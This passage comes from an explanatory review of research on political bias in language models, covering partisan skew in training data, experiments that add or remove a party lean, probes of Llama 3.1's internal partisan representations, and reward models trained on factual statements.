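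As a check, the researchers looked at documents from 94 American news outlets that they could place on the left or right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents in the three collections that record web addresses. The check covered only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right, although the researchers call the estimate classifier-free. The list also has 74 outlets on the left and 20 on the right, so left-leaning outlets would have supplied 79% of the documents even if every outlet had supplied the same number. The left skew is probably real, since it appears in every collection and the classifier misses more left-leaning text than right-leaning text, but its size is uncertain.

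### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues compared documents and models on eight policies, because a surplus of left-leaning documents doesn't show how a model will answer a question about immigration. The left usually supports four of the policies: a larger welfare state, an open foreign policy, stronger environmental protection, and a liberal society (civil rights and equality for women and minorities). The right usually supports the other four: free-market economics, budget restraint, law and order, and limits on migration.

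A language model judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. The researchers tested two models for this job on 200 documents that humans had labeled. The models' average precision (the share of their labels that were correct) was 77% and 78%, and both did worst on law and order, at 69%. The researchers then measured the stances of Olmo 3, Falcon and Pythia on the same policies.

At every stage of training, Olmo 3's answers favoured the four left-wing policies and opposed free-market economics, budget restraint and limits on migration. On law and order, the answers and most of the training data showed hardly any stance.

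Each comparison between a model and its data uses eight pairs of numbers, one for each policy. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. An r of 1 means they lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The average r over seven comparisons was 0.88.

With only eight points, r has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Pythia's 0.66 is below that threshold, and the confidence interval around Falcon's 0.88 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The other five comparisons all involve Olmo 3 at different stages, so the average mostly reflects one family of models.

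The choice of policies also raises r. Suppose a collection of documents favours the left-wing side of every issue by 30 points and a model favours it by 50. The left supports four of the policies and opposes the other four, so four are plotted at (+30, +50) and four at (−30, −50), and r is exactly 1. But this shows only that the data and the model both lean left. If the researchers had instead scored every issue from left to right, a high r would mean that the model leaned furthest on the issues where its data did, which would be much better evidence.

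The correlation also does not link a model's answers to its own training data in particular. The stances in RefinedWeb, Falcon's training data, and the Pile, Pythia's training data, correlate at 0.997, so Falcon's answers must match the Pile about as well as they match RefinedWeb.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. They think pre-training accounts for most of the match, because Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished one and the correlation rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after fine-tuning. However, base models answer such questions inconsistently. The stance in the fine-tuning data was also significantly stronger than in the pre-training data on five of the eight issues, always towards the left, so post-training could have added to the lean.

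### Experiments that changed the data

Showing that training text causes a political lean requires changing the text and keeping everything else the same. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pre-training of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, on six collections of text: news articles and Reddit posts, each from the left, the centre and the right.

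Training on partisan text generally moved the models' scores on the Political Compass Test toward that text's side. Most of the shifts were small. The largest came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, which runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). More text and more passes through it did not produce extreme models.

Feng and colleagues concluded that a model's original bias is hard to change. If so, that applies to adding a lean as much as to removing one. PoliTune later shifted the lean of newer models with a few thousand examples, but these were answers to political requests, whereas Feng and colleagues used plain articles and posts. A model may learn political answers more readily from example answers than from other text.

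They also fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation. Versions trained on one side's text were better at catching false claims from the other side's media. Training on right-leaning Reddit posts lowered overall accuracy from 88.8% to 86.0%, and training on left-leaning posts lowered it to 87.8%. A system that combined the partisan versions reached 90.9%, higher than any single version.

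Stronger causal evidence comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched an open collection of web text for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found matches in over 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place.

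The researchers then further pre-trained Llama 2 on scripted news. They trained comparison copies on other state-controlled news covering the same topics and dates, and on ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave all the copies standard post-training in English.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The comparison texts also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

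This experiment has the comparison text that many fine-tuning studies lack, and the effect survived post-training. But Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, which probably made it easy to influence. Waight and colleagues expect such effects to be strongest in languages that are scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country. American politics in English is close to the opposite case, because a model's training data already includes a great deal of text about it from many sources.

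The experiment closest to removing a left lean comes from *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, November 2026). Simulated users first argued with several models about political propositions for five turns, and other models judged whether the tested model accepted the user's argument. The researchers varied the user's politics separately from the position the user defended. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it because it expands the state. Even when both defended the same position, the models accepted the left-wing user's argument about 14 percentage points more often.

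They then trained copies of two Qwen3 models on political text from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI, using 52,304 articles that appear in both. In the smaller model, left-wing users had an advantage of 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and a disadvantage of 1.2 points after training on Grokipedia. In the larger model, their advantage was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia.

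The copies trained on Wikipedia show that further training on just any encyclopedia articles would not have removed the gap. One round of training on existing text from Grokipedia almost eliminated a measurable left lean in the larger model, which counts against a strong form of the claim that bias is harder to remove than to add. But a gap near zero does not establish balance, because it compares only ordinary left-wing and right-wing users, and the training also made both models relatively more receptive to the radical right. Elbouanani and colleagues were also not aiming for a gap of zero. The Grokipedia articles happened to shift these two models by about as much as they leaned, and might push a model with a weaker lean well to the right.

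### What base models find predictable

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoided questionnaires such as Rozado's, on which base models had scored near the political centre. They measured instead how well models predict the texts of different parties, using perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole text and L is the number of tokens in it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Lower values mean better prediction.

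The researchers tested five base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and the post-trained version of each. The texts were party manifestos, debates in national parliaments and speeches in the European Parliament, in 37 languages altogether. The researchers matched the lengths of the manifestos and national debates across parties, because models predict longer texts more easily.

For the manifestos, they ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages, with 4 points for the best-predicted family and 0 for the worst, so equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. (For this ranking they used a close relative of perplexity that divides by characters instead of tokens.)

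| Party family | Average points across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The models predicted nationalist and radical-right texts worst and social-democratic texts best or nearly best. They predicted conservative texts better than those of parties to the left of the social democrats, so this is not a simple preference for the left. In the European Parliament, they predicted texts from the main centre-right and centre-left groups equally well, and those from a Eurosceptic right-wing group almost as well.

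Post-training did little to change how perplexity varied by party. On European Parliament speeches, each base model's perplexities across parties correlated with those of its post-trained version at 0.97 to 0.99.

A model can predict a text well without agreeing with it, as when it completes a familiar slogan and then criticises it. Texts from parties that often govern may also be easier to predict because there is more of them online or because they use a more standard official style. Still, the differences seem to have practical effects. When Lerner and Yvon compared perplexity with translation quality, the post-trained models tended to produce worse translations for the parties whose texts they predicted badly, which is a political bias even if the models have no opinion about those parties.

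These results add to the doubts about the near-centre scores. Lerner and Yvon also cite recent work which found that surveys can't measure the bias of base models, because the answers vary too much with the wording of the question. Ceron and colleagues did find a weak left lean in base models. In base form, Olmo 3 had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. Pre-training seems to make a model more familiar with some kinds of political language than others and to give it a faint left lean on policy, which post-training may then turn into consistent answers.

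### What equal counts would take

If the training text contributes to the lean, a developer might try to balance it. The sample from Dolma 3, the main pre-training set for Olmo 3, contained 18,196 left-leaning documents and 10,260 right-leaning ones. To make the counts equal, a developer would have to add about 77% more right-leaning documents or remove about 44% of the left-leaning ones.

Even this target depends on the classifier. If it missed documents at the same rates as Qwen did in the news test, and false alarms are ignored, the sample would have contained about 36,000 left-leaning documents and 14,100 right-leaning ones. Equalizing the counts would then require adding about 155% more right-leaning documents, and adding 77% would close only about half the gap.

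Equal totals can also hide large imbalances on particular issues. In RefinedWeb, the researchers counted 7,057 left-wing stances and 3,098 right-wing ones across the eight policies. A developer could equalise these totals by multiplying the weight of every right-wing stance by 2.28. The table shows how this would affect five of the issues.

| Issue | Left-wing stances | Right-wing stances | Left share before | Left share after |
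|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 79% | 63% |
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | 76% | 58% |
| Welfare state | 658 | 310 | 68% | 48% |
| Law and order | 919 | 705 | 57% | 36% |
| Migration | 280 | 234 | 54% | 34% |

The text on the welfare state is now close to even, but the text on the environment still leans left, and the text on migration, which started out nearly even, now leans clearly right. This is the same problem as in the earlier example, where one dial controlled three topics, but here the counts are real. The developer could weight each issue separately, but she would have to decide what the issues are, and many documents cover several at once.

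Left-leaning and right-leaning texts also tend to cover different topics. In the revised study, the topics found mainly in left-leaning text included racial and LGBTQ minorities, renewable energy and affordable housing, while those found mainly in right-leaning text included taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Adding more right-leaning documents of the same kind would give a model more conservative writing about guns, but not necessarily a conservative view of housing.

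Balancing the data could also lower its quality. The first version of the study covered the 25 most common web sources in each set. In Olmo 2's late pre-training data, blogs among those sources supplied 21% of the right-leaning documents and 7% of the left-leaning ones, while prominent news outlets supplied 1% and 14%. Repeating right-leaning documents would therefore repeat many blog posts, and deleting left-leaning ones would remove news reports that also contain facts. A model trained on the result might give conservative arguments as often as liberal ones but write the conservative ones less well.

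Documents labelled neutral make up about 95% of the pre-training samples. The label covers both text without politics and political text without an obvious lean. A topic analysis suggests that these documents are mostly conversation, programming, arithmetic, medical research and similar material. But a page about vaccine safety or the causes of climate change could count as neutral and still affect a model's answers on contested subjects. The classifier is also least accurate at separating neutral text from text with a political lean, and it labels many left-leaning articles neutral.

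Ceron and colleagues have a different reason for not recommending equal shares. They argue that real neutrality is impossible because giving every opinion the same opportunity, including the defence of Nazism, could violate constitutions or human rights. They ask developers instead to document the political make-up of their data so that others can trace the sources of a model's behaviour. Their argument works against equal space for every opinion, but it is weaker against a developer who excludes extremists and wants similar amounts of mainstream liberal and conservative text. The main objection to her plan is practical, because equal amounts of text could still produce a model that is one-sided about migration, and she would find out only by testing its answers.

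## Llama 3.1 before and after alignment training

Balanced answers don't show whether training removed a model's political lean or only stopped the model from expressing it. If the lean is only hidden, it may return when someone changes the model. In *The Neutral Mask* (June 2026), the political scientist Wendy Tam looks for hidden partisanship inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Meta published both the base model and the post-trained version, called Instruct, so outsiders can compare their internal states.

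Tam calls the training between the two versions "alignment training". For Llama 3.1, this was several rounds of fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and DPO.

### Finding a partisan direction

Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 layers. Each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state, that represents the text so far. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads this list. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the total predicts something about the text, such as its author's party. If h is the hidden state and ω the list of weights, the score is

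s = h · ω = h₁ω₁ + h₂ω₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆ω₄₀₉₆.

The researcher fits the weights to labelled examples without changing the language model. Together the weights define a direction, and moving a hidden state along it raises or lowers the score, depending on which way the state moves.

Tam trained her probes on the Instruct model's hidden states for the 190,491 congressional tweets, with positive scores for Republican text and negative for Democratic. In the first few layers, the probes did little better than chance. At layer 18, which she used from then on, a random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. In her earlier study of the same model, Tam had prompted it to name the party of a tweet's author, and its answers were right 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but she takes the gap as a sign that the model contains more partisan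 information than its answers show.

### Eighty-four unfinished sentences

Tam then gave both versions 84 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is". She used the probe to score the hidden state for each prompt.

| Score across 84 prompts | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
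| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |

The range of scores shrank more than fourfold. This slightly overstates the change because the base model's top score, almost five standard deviations above the average, comes from a single prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The standard deviation, which depends less on any one prompt, shrank more than threefold.

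Training also changed the text the model wrote. The base model continued the abortion sentence with "a right, not a privilege", while the Instruct model called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and summarised arguments for and against. The base model took different sides on different topics, calling Medicare for All a disaster for the American people and Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. In these examples, training suppressed the model's habit of taking sides more than it suppressed a lean towards one side.

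### Five policy features

A probe produces one score and doesn't show what contributes to it. To find out, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by adding together entries from a dictionary of directions. Her dictionary had 32,768 entries, called features, and the autoencoder could use only 64 for each hidden state. This limit makes each feature more likely to represent something recognisable, such as a topic or a writing style. The researcher finds out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

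Tam ranked the features by how much they helped to predict a tweet's party, then read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the top ones. She identified five with clear political content:

- attacks on the Biden administration
- general Republican opposition
- Republican messages about crime and inflation
- Democratic advocacy for legislation
- Democratic advocacy on abortion and guns

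For each feature, at least 28 of the 30 tweets were on the same side.

In the base model, these features were active on a few of the 84 prompts. The anti-Biden feature was active on the prompt about the Heritage Foundation. The abortion and guns feature was active on six, including one about a healthy breakfast, one about retirement savings and one about buying a car. In the Instruct model, all five features were at zero on every prompt.

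To test whether such features affect the text, Tam pushed the hidden states of both models along the features' directions as they generated text. The base model's text moved towards the corresponding party, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. She concludes that alignment training stopped the partisan directions from affecting the text but left them in place, and she calls the resulting neutrality functional rather than structural.

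Tam also notes that the push changed the partisan score equally in both models, and takes this as evidence that the Instruct model's internal states still respond. But the equal change follows from arithmetic, because adding a fixed amount of one direction to a hidden state changes the score by the same amount in any model.

### How strong is the evidence?

The main weakness is that Tam trained the probe on the Instruct model and applied it to the base model. She acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore can't be interpreted as Republican or Democratic, and that measuring that model's partisan leaning would require a probe trained on it.

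Research on a different kind of bias suggests the problem could be serious. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how models abandon correct answers when a prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong suggestion. They gave identical prompts to the base and post-trained versions of five model families, including Llama 3.1 8B, and learned a direction for the bias from each version's internal states. In four families, the base and post-trained directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Post-training also made the signal three to five times stronger. If partisan directions change as much, Tam's probe measured something other than partisanship in the base model.

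Some evidence points the other way. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between words, in Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of the ten early heads most important for agreement with a user's opinion were the same before and after post-training, as were nine of the ten most important late heads. The base model's response to Tam's steering also suggests that at least some partisan directions carry over.

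The format of the prompts may also be a problem. *The Neutral Mask* doesn't say whether the Instruct model received the prompts in its chat format, which puts the same markers around every message. If it did, and Tam read the hidden states after those markers, the shared ending could have narrowed the range of scores without any change in how the model represents politics.

Some of the Instruct model's neutrality may also depend on the chat format. In Tam's earlier study, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care". In the later one, it responded to the same words with a neutral description of the policy. The comparison isn't exact, because Tam had removed the partisan direction in the earlier test. But a switch to the chat format would explain why the model answered the later prompt instead of completing it.

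The inactivity of the five features is also less striking than it seems, because the autoencoder can use only 64 of its 32,768 features at a time, which leaves most at zero on most prompts. For the base model, the paper names only seven activations out of a possible 420. Tam also found the five features in the Instruct model's own responses to tweets, so they still activate in that model when the text is partisan enough.

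The Instruct model's scores are hard to interpret. Nearly all of them fall on the Republican side, and their average, 0.169, is higher than the 0.080 average for Republican tweets, yet Tam describes the text as neutral. She attributes 0.114 of the average to a constant in the autoencoder, which she says reflects where congressional tweets fall on the partisan scale. This can't be the full explanation, because the average for all tweets must lie between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080, which is below 0.114. She traces most of the features' contribution to a single feature that responds to numbered points and formal language, which the Republican tweets in her data used more. The probe evidently picks up style as well as politics, so its score is a poor measure of lean in anything other than tweets.

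The paper also does not report any independent grading of the answers or any paired prompts. The quoted part of the Instruct model's answer about federal diversity programs gives only the programs' official aims, which a critic might not consider neutral. A test that asks for a model's own position can also produce different results. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, models could support a politician's post, oppose it or stay neutral, and most tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party.

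The result may also be particular to Llama. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three small models. Some methods made it easier for a probe to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, some made it harder and some changed little. DPO, which Meta used for Llama 3.1, made telling them apart harder in two of the three models.

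### Recognising partisanship without taking a side

Tam's best-supported finding is that the Instruct model can distinguish Republican from Democratic language while usually writing in a neutral style. This is not evidence of a hidden lean, because a model must be able to distinguish the two sides to write good speeches for and against tariffs, or to detect one side's vocabulary in its own writing. A hidden lean would require that the model still tends towards one side and that something else keeps that tendency out of its answers.

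Tam's earlier experiments suggest that deleting the partisan direction would not produce balance. When she removed it while the model was writing, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but took a conservative position on Medicare for All and a liberal one on repealing Obamacare. She suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore it. Pushing the model along the direction had clearer effects. The model reversed positions and invented quotations from real politicians, although its text sometimes favored the opposite side from the one intended. In this model, altering the hidden states added partisanship more reliably than it removed it.

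Users can get partisan text from a model without access to its internals. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on summarising transcripts. A partisan request lowered their average neutrality score from 4.24 to 2.14. Llama 3.1 70B wrote more polished summaries than a Llama model with 8 billion parameters but was still biased, so size alone does not remove the bias. However, slanting a summary on request is a political bias only if the model does so more readily for one side.

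Tam's account would help to explain why adding a lean takes so little training. If post-training leaves a model's partisan knowledge in place, fine-tuning only has to bring it back into use, which may be why Wachter and colleagues needed only a few dozen examples. The account is more encouraging about removal than the paper's title suggests, because it implies that a developer can get balanced answers without erasing that knowledge. The difficulty would be keeping the answers balanced through later training.

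### Why fine-tuned models drift back

Ji and colleagues explain this kind of fragility by treating a language model as a compression program. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text. A model with limited capacity compresses several datasets best by giving priority to the largest, which is the pre-training data. When further training disturbs the model, it loses most of what it learned from the smallest dataset.

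They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both springs, and the weaker one stretches further. In simplified form,

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂,

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the change in how far the model's output differs from it, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the pre-training data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, a small disturbance moves the model about 1,000 times further from the alignment data. The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the data together, whereas real training takes the datasets in turn.

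Ji and colleagues tested whether a model returns to an earlier stage of fine-tuning more easily than it advances to a later one. They saved three copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forwards) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss, meaning fewer prediction errors, in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss in one comparison was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. Other differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 and 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

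A second experiment measured how quickly models lost what they had learned. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more examples in the first round began the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster. The initial drop was also steeper in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters than in smaller ones, and in models with more pre-training. If the trend continues, balance could be more fragile in large commercial models, but the experiment didn't test any.

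Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models they had trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless examples. This supports the earlier prediction that adding a lean can be as easy to undo as removing one.

They also trained models in one direction, reversed the training until the models behaved roughly as they had at the start, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour, which a pull towards pre-training does not explain. If political leanings work the same way, a model that was once partisan could give balanced answers and still be unusually easy to make partisan again.

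Models that had learned safety from answers in many styles also kept it longer than models that had learned it from a fixed template. This suggests that a developer should train on many kinds of balanced answers, not just on lists of arguments that open by calling the topic complex. But neither Huang and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues tested political balance.

### Taking a party lean out again

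Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model partisan leanings and then tried to remove them. They used 200 survey questions on which the most common answers among Democrats and Republicans differ. They fine-tuned eleven copies on reworded versions of some of these questions, with the share of Democratic answers ranging from 0% to 100%. They then tested the copies on the original wording. Among answers that matched one party, the most Republican copy never gave the Democratic answer, and the most Democratic copy gave it 99% of the time.

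The researchers then retrained each copy to find the mixture of Democratic and Republican answers that would make it side with each party equally often. With ordinary fine-tuning, a mixture with 40% to 60% Democratic answers was enough for every copy, however partisan. DPO preserved more of the old lean, so a balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other party. In some training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, no mixture restored equality.

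This fits with *Value Drifts* (2025), which found that fine-tuning sets a model's values and that widely used preference data barely change them, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. Preference training can override those values when the two answers express very different ones, as they did in PoliTune. A developer who finds a political lean hard to remove may therefore be using the wrong method or the wrong answer pairs.

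Ordinary fine-tuning can easily overshoot when the goal is the middle. On the questions it covered, the copies exaggerated any imbalance in the training answers, so a 60–40 mixture produced a lean stronger than 60–40.

Liu and colleagues also tested how stable the results were by fine-tuning each copy again, this time towards the party it agreed with less, and counting how many of its answers switched sides.

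| Lean after first stage | Lean after final stage | Answers switched, two-stage training | Answers switched, three-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Democratic | 26% | 28% |
| Democratic | Neutral | 39% | 26% |
| Democratic | Republican | 35% | 62% |
| Republican | Republican | 20% | 25% |
| Republican | Neutral | 28% | 84% |
| Republican | Democratic | 37% | 83% |

Copies that had kept their original lean were usually the most stable. In two of the four comparisons, copies whose lean had been reversed switched more often than copies that had become neutral. In the other two, the rates were within four points of each other. These results don't suggest that removing a lean is especially fragile.

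However, a copy could count as "neutral" while taking a side on every question, if it gave the Democratic answer to half of them and the Republican answer to the rest. The researchers had also added these leans themselves through fine-tuning. Their results show that ordinary fine-tuning can remove a recent party lean about as easily as it can add one, but a lean from pre-training might be harder to remove, especially if Ji and colleagues are right about the influence of the larger dataset.

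## Reward models trained to prefer true statements

A developer who doesn't trust people to judge political answers fairly might train a model on plain facts instead. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried this with reward models, whose scores are used to train other models. The facts had almost no political content, but most of the reward models still preferred left-leaning statements. The study is two years old and its models were small, but later work makes the result easier to interpret.

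### From facts to political statements

In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were further right than their fine-tuned versions, which suggested that post-training adds a left lean. But post-training usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was unclear which caused the lean.

Fulay and colleagues first tested three open reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average than right-leaning ones. The gap was wider in the larger models, though the models also differed in training data and methods.

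To isolate truthfulness, the researchers trained new reward models on pairs of true and false statements from four datasets.

| Dataset | Content | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Facts drawn from Wikipedia | Usain Bolt is a sprinter | Usain Bolt cannot compete in sports |
| SciQ | Science questions | The ozone layer blocks UV radiation | The ozone layer blocks pollution |
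| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | Saying "Bloody Mary" to a mirror shows you your reflection | It summons Bloody Mary |
| Generated facts | Obvious facts and falsehoods from GPT-4 and Gemini | The British Museum is in London | The Danube is Africa's longest river |

The standard way to train a reward model on such pairs is to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(true) − r(false)),

where r is the model's score for a statement and σ is the same function as in the DPO formula. The loss falls as the true statement's score rises above the false one's. The model can achieve this by using any feature that separates the two, including a habit of phrasing. Nothing in the formula determines how it should score an opinion, which is neither true nor false.

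The researchers started from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size on each dataset five times, using different random splits of the data. They used the resulting models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one is that employers should decide.

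### A left lean, but not on every topic

Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap usually grew with model size. Jad Kabbara, one of the researchers, said in MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* that the team was "actually quite surprised".

The paper estimates the lean on each topic with a regression, adding one coefficient for a statement's political side in general to an adjustment for that topic. In the table, negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. Reward scores have no fixed unit, so numbers can be compared within a column but not between columns.

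| Topic | Trained on facts | Trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

Fulay and colleagues name climate, energy and labour unions as topics with an especially strong left lean. For climate, this is true mainly of the models trained on human preferences. Climate ranked only sixth of 15 topics in the models trained on facts, which also preferred right-leaning statements on the death penalty. The lean on healthcare and taxation was small enough that it may be noise.

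Later evidence on size is mixed. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger chat models scored further towards the libertarian left on the Political Compass Test. *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a project by Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tested 30 models by changing only the political cues in otherwise matched material. More capable models were less influenced by the politics of the person whose work they were judging. But when the evidence itself was politically framed, the models leaned further left, and the more capable ones did no better.

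### Politics and style in the training data

Fulay and colleagues searched the four datasets for political content that could have caused the lean, using keywords and then reading the matches. About 2% of TruthfulQA was political, and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. Few of these examples favoured a side, though the answer to one question, about what is mainly to blame for recent global warming, was "human actions". The researchers removed the political examples before training, so those examples can't explain the lean. They also had GPT-3.5 check 1,000 examples from each dataset, and it found little political content.

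Style is harder to rule out. Three of the ten false FEVER statements printed in the paper contain the word "only", and none of the true ones do. The word also appears in a right-leaning political statement that marriage should "only be between a man and a woman". A model that had learned to give lower scores to statements containing "only" would mark this one down for a reason unrelated to marriage.

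To test for such cues, the researchers trained a much simpler model on each dataset that could use only single words and sequences of two or three words. On the generated facts, it showed a political lean similar to that of the larger models, so phrasing may explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to theirs. But this test can't detect subtler cues, such as an overconfident tone.

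The political statements could also explain the left-leaning bias. A small Gemma model gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative. In one pair on clean energy, the left-leaning statement promises jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one complains of distorted markets and wasted taxes. A model that preferred optimistic sentences would favour the left-leaning statement. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a systematic difference in style.

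### Where the lean might come from

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that honest and harmless models must lean left. Denial of climate change and of vaccine efficacy is more common on the far right, so an honest model will contradict that side more often. Developers also train models to avoid harm and be fair, which liberals emphasise, but not to respect loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues to support the argument about honesty.

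The experiment gives little support to the idea that well-supported findings explain the lean. Most of the example statements in the paper say what people or governments should do, and no scientific finding makes "paid family leave should be mandated" true. The lean was also over three times as strong on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values and competing interests, as on climate change. If well-supported findings explained the lean, it should be strongest on climate change, where one side more often rejects expert evidence.

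Training on facts could still affect a model's political leaning indirectly. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that language models learn "entangled representations", so training for one purpose can have unintended effects. If text that sounds like an expert source also tends to express left-leaning opinions, a model trained to favour expert-sounding text may come to favour those opinions too.

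AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, found a similar link between truth and social class. They asked models whether claims were true, varying only the job of the person who posted them. A lower-status job pushed the base version of OLMo 2 slightly towards "true" and the fine-tuned version slightly towards "false". The model could identify the job equally well at every stage of training, so fine-tuning had changed how it used the information. The effect was under one percentage point, and none of seven commercial models showed the same bias against lower-status jobs. Researchers could use this method to test whether training on facts changes how a model links truth to political party.

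The datasets may also reflect the choices of the people who wrote them. Wikipedia's editors decide which facts get an article, and people who write test questions decide which misconceptions are worth correcting. Removing political examples doesn't undo these choices. The four datasets have different origins, so one author's preferences can't explain the whole pattern, though a shared outlook might.

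The lean may instead come from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models based on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Relative to each other, the Llama versions favoured words about individual achievement and the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, as their base models had. It took about 100,000 preference pairs to largely close this gap, and a similar gap between Qwen and the other two remained even then.

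By comparison, the set of generated facts had only about 2,000 pairs, so training on it could easily have left Pythia's earlier associations in place. Ceron and colleagues found that Pythia leaned slightly left from the start. I think the base model is most likely the main source of the lean, but Christian and colleagues did not test party politics. Their method also compares base models with one another, so it would not detect a lean that all of them shared.

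Fulay and colleagues' experiment rules out overt political content as the cause of the lean and makes simple phrasing an unlikely cause for three of the datasets, but it can't distinguish between the remaining explanations. A useful control would be to train the same models on the same pairs with the labels reversed, so that they preferred falsehoods. If learning to prefer truth causes the lean, the lean should reverse, whereas a lean from the base model should persist. A lean caused by style cues would reverse too, so the researchers would also need true and false statements with matching styles.

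### When the evidence has a political lean

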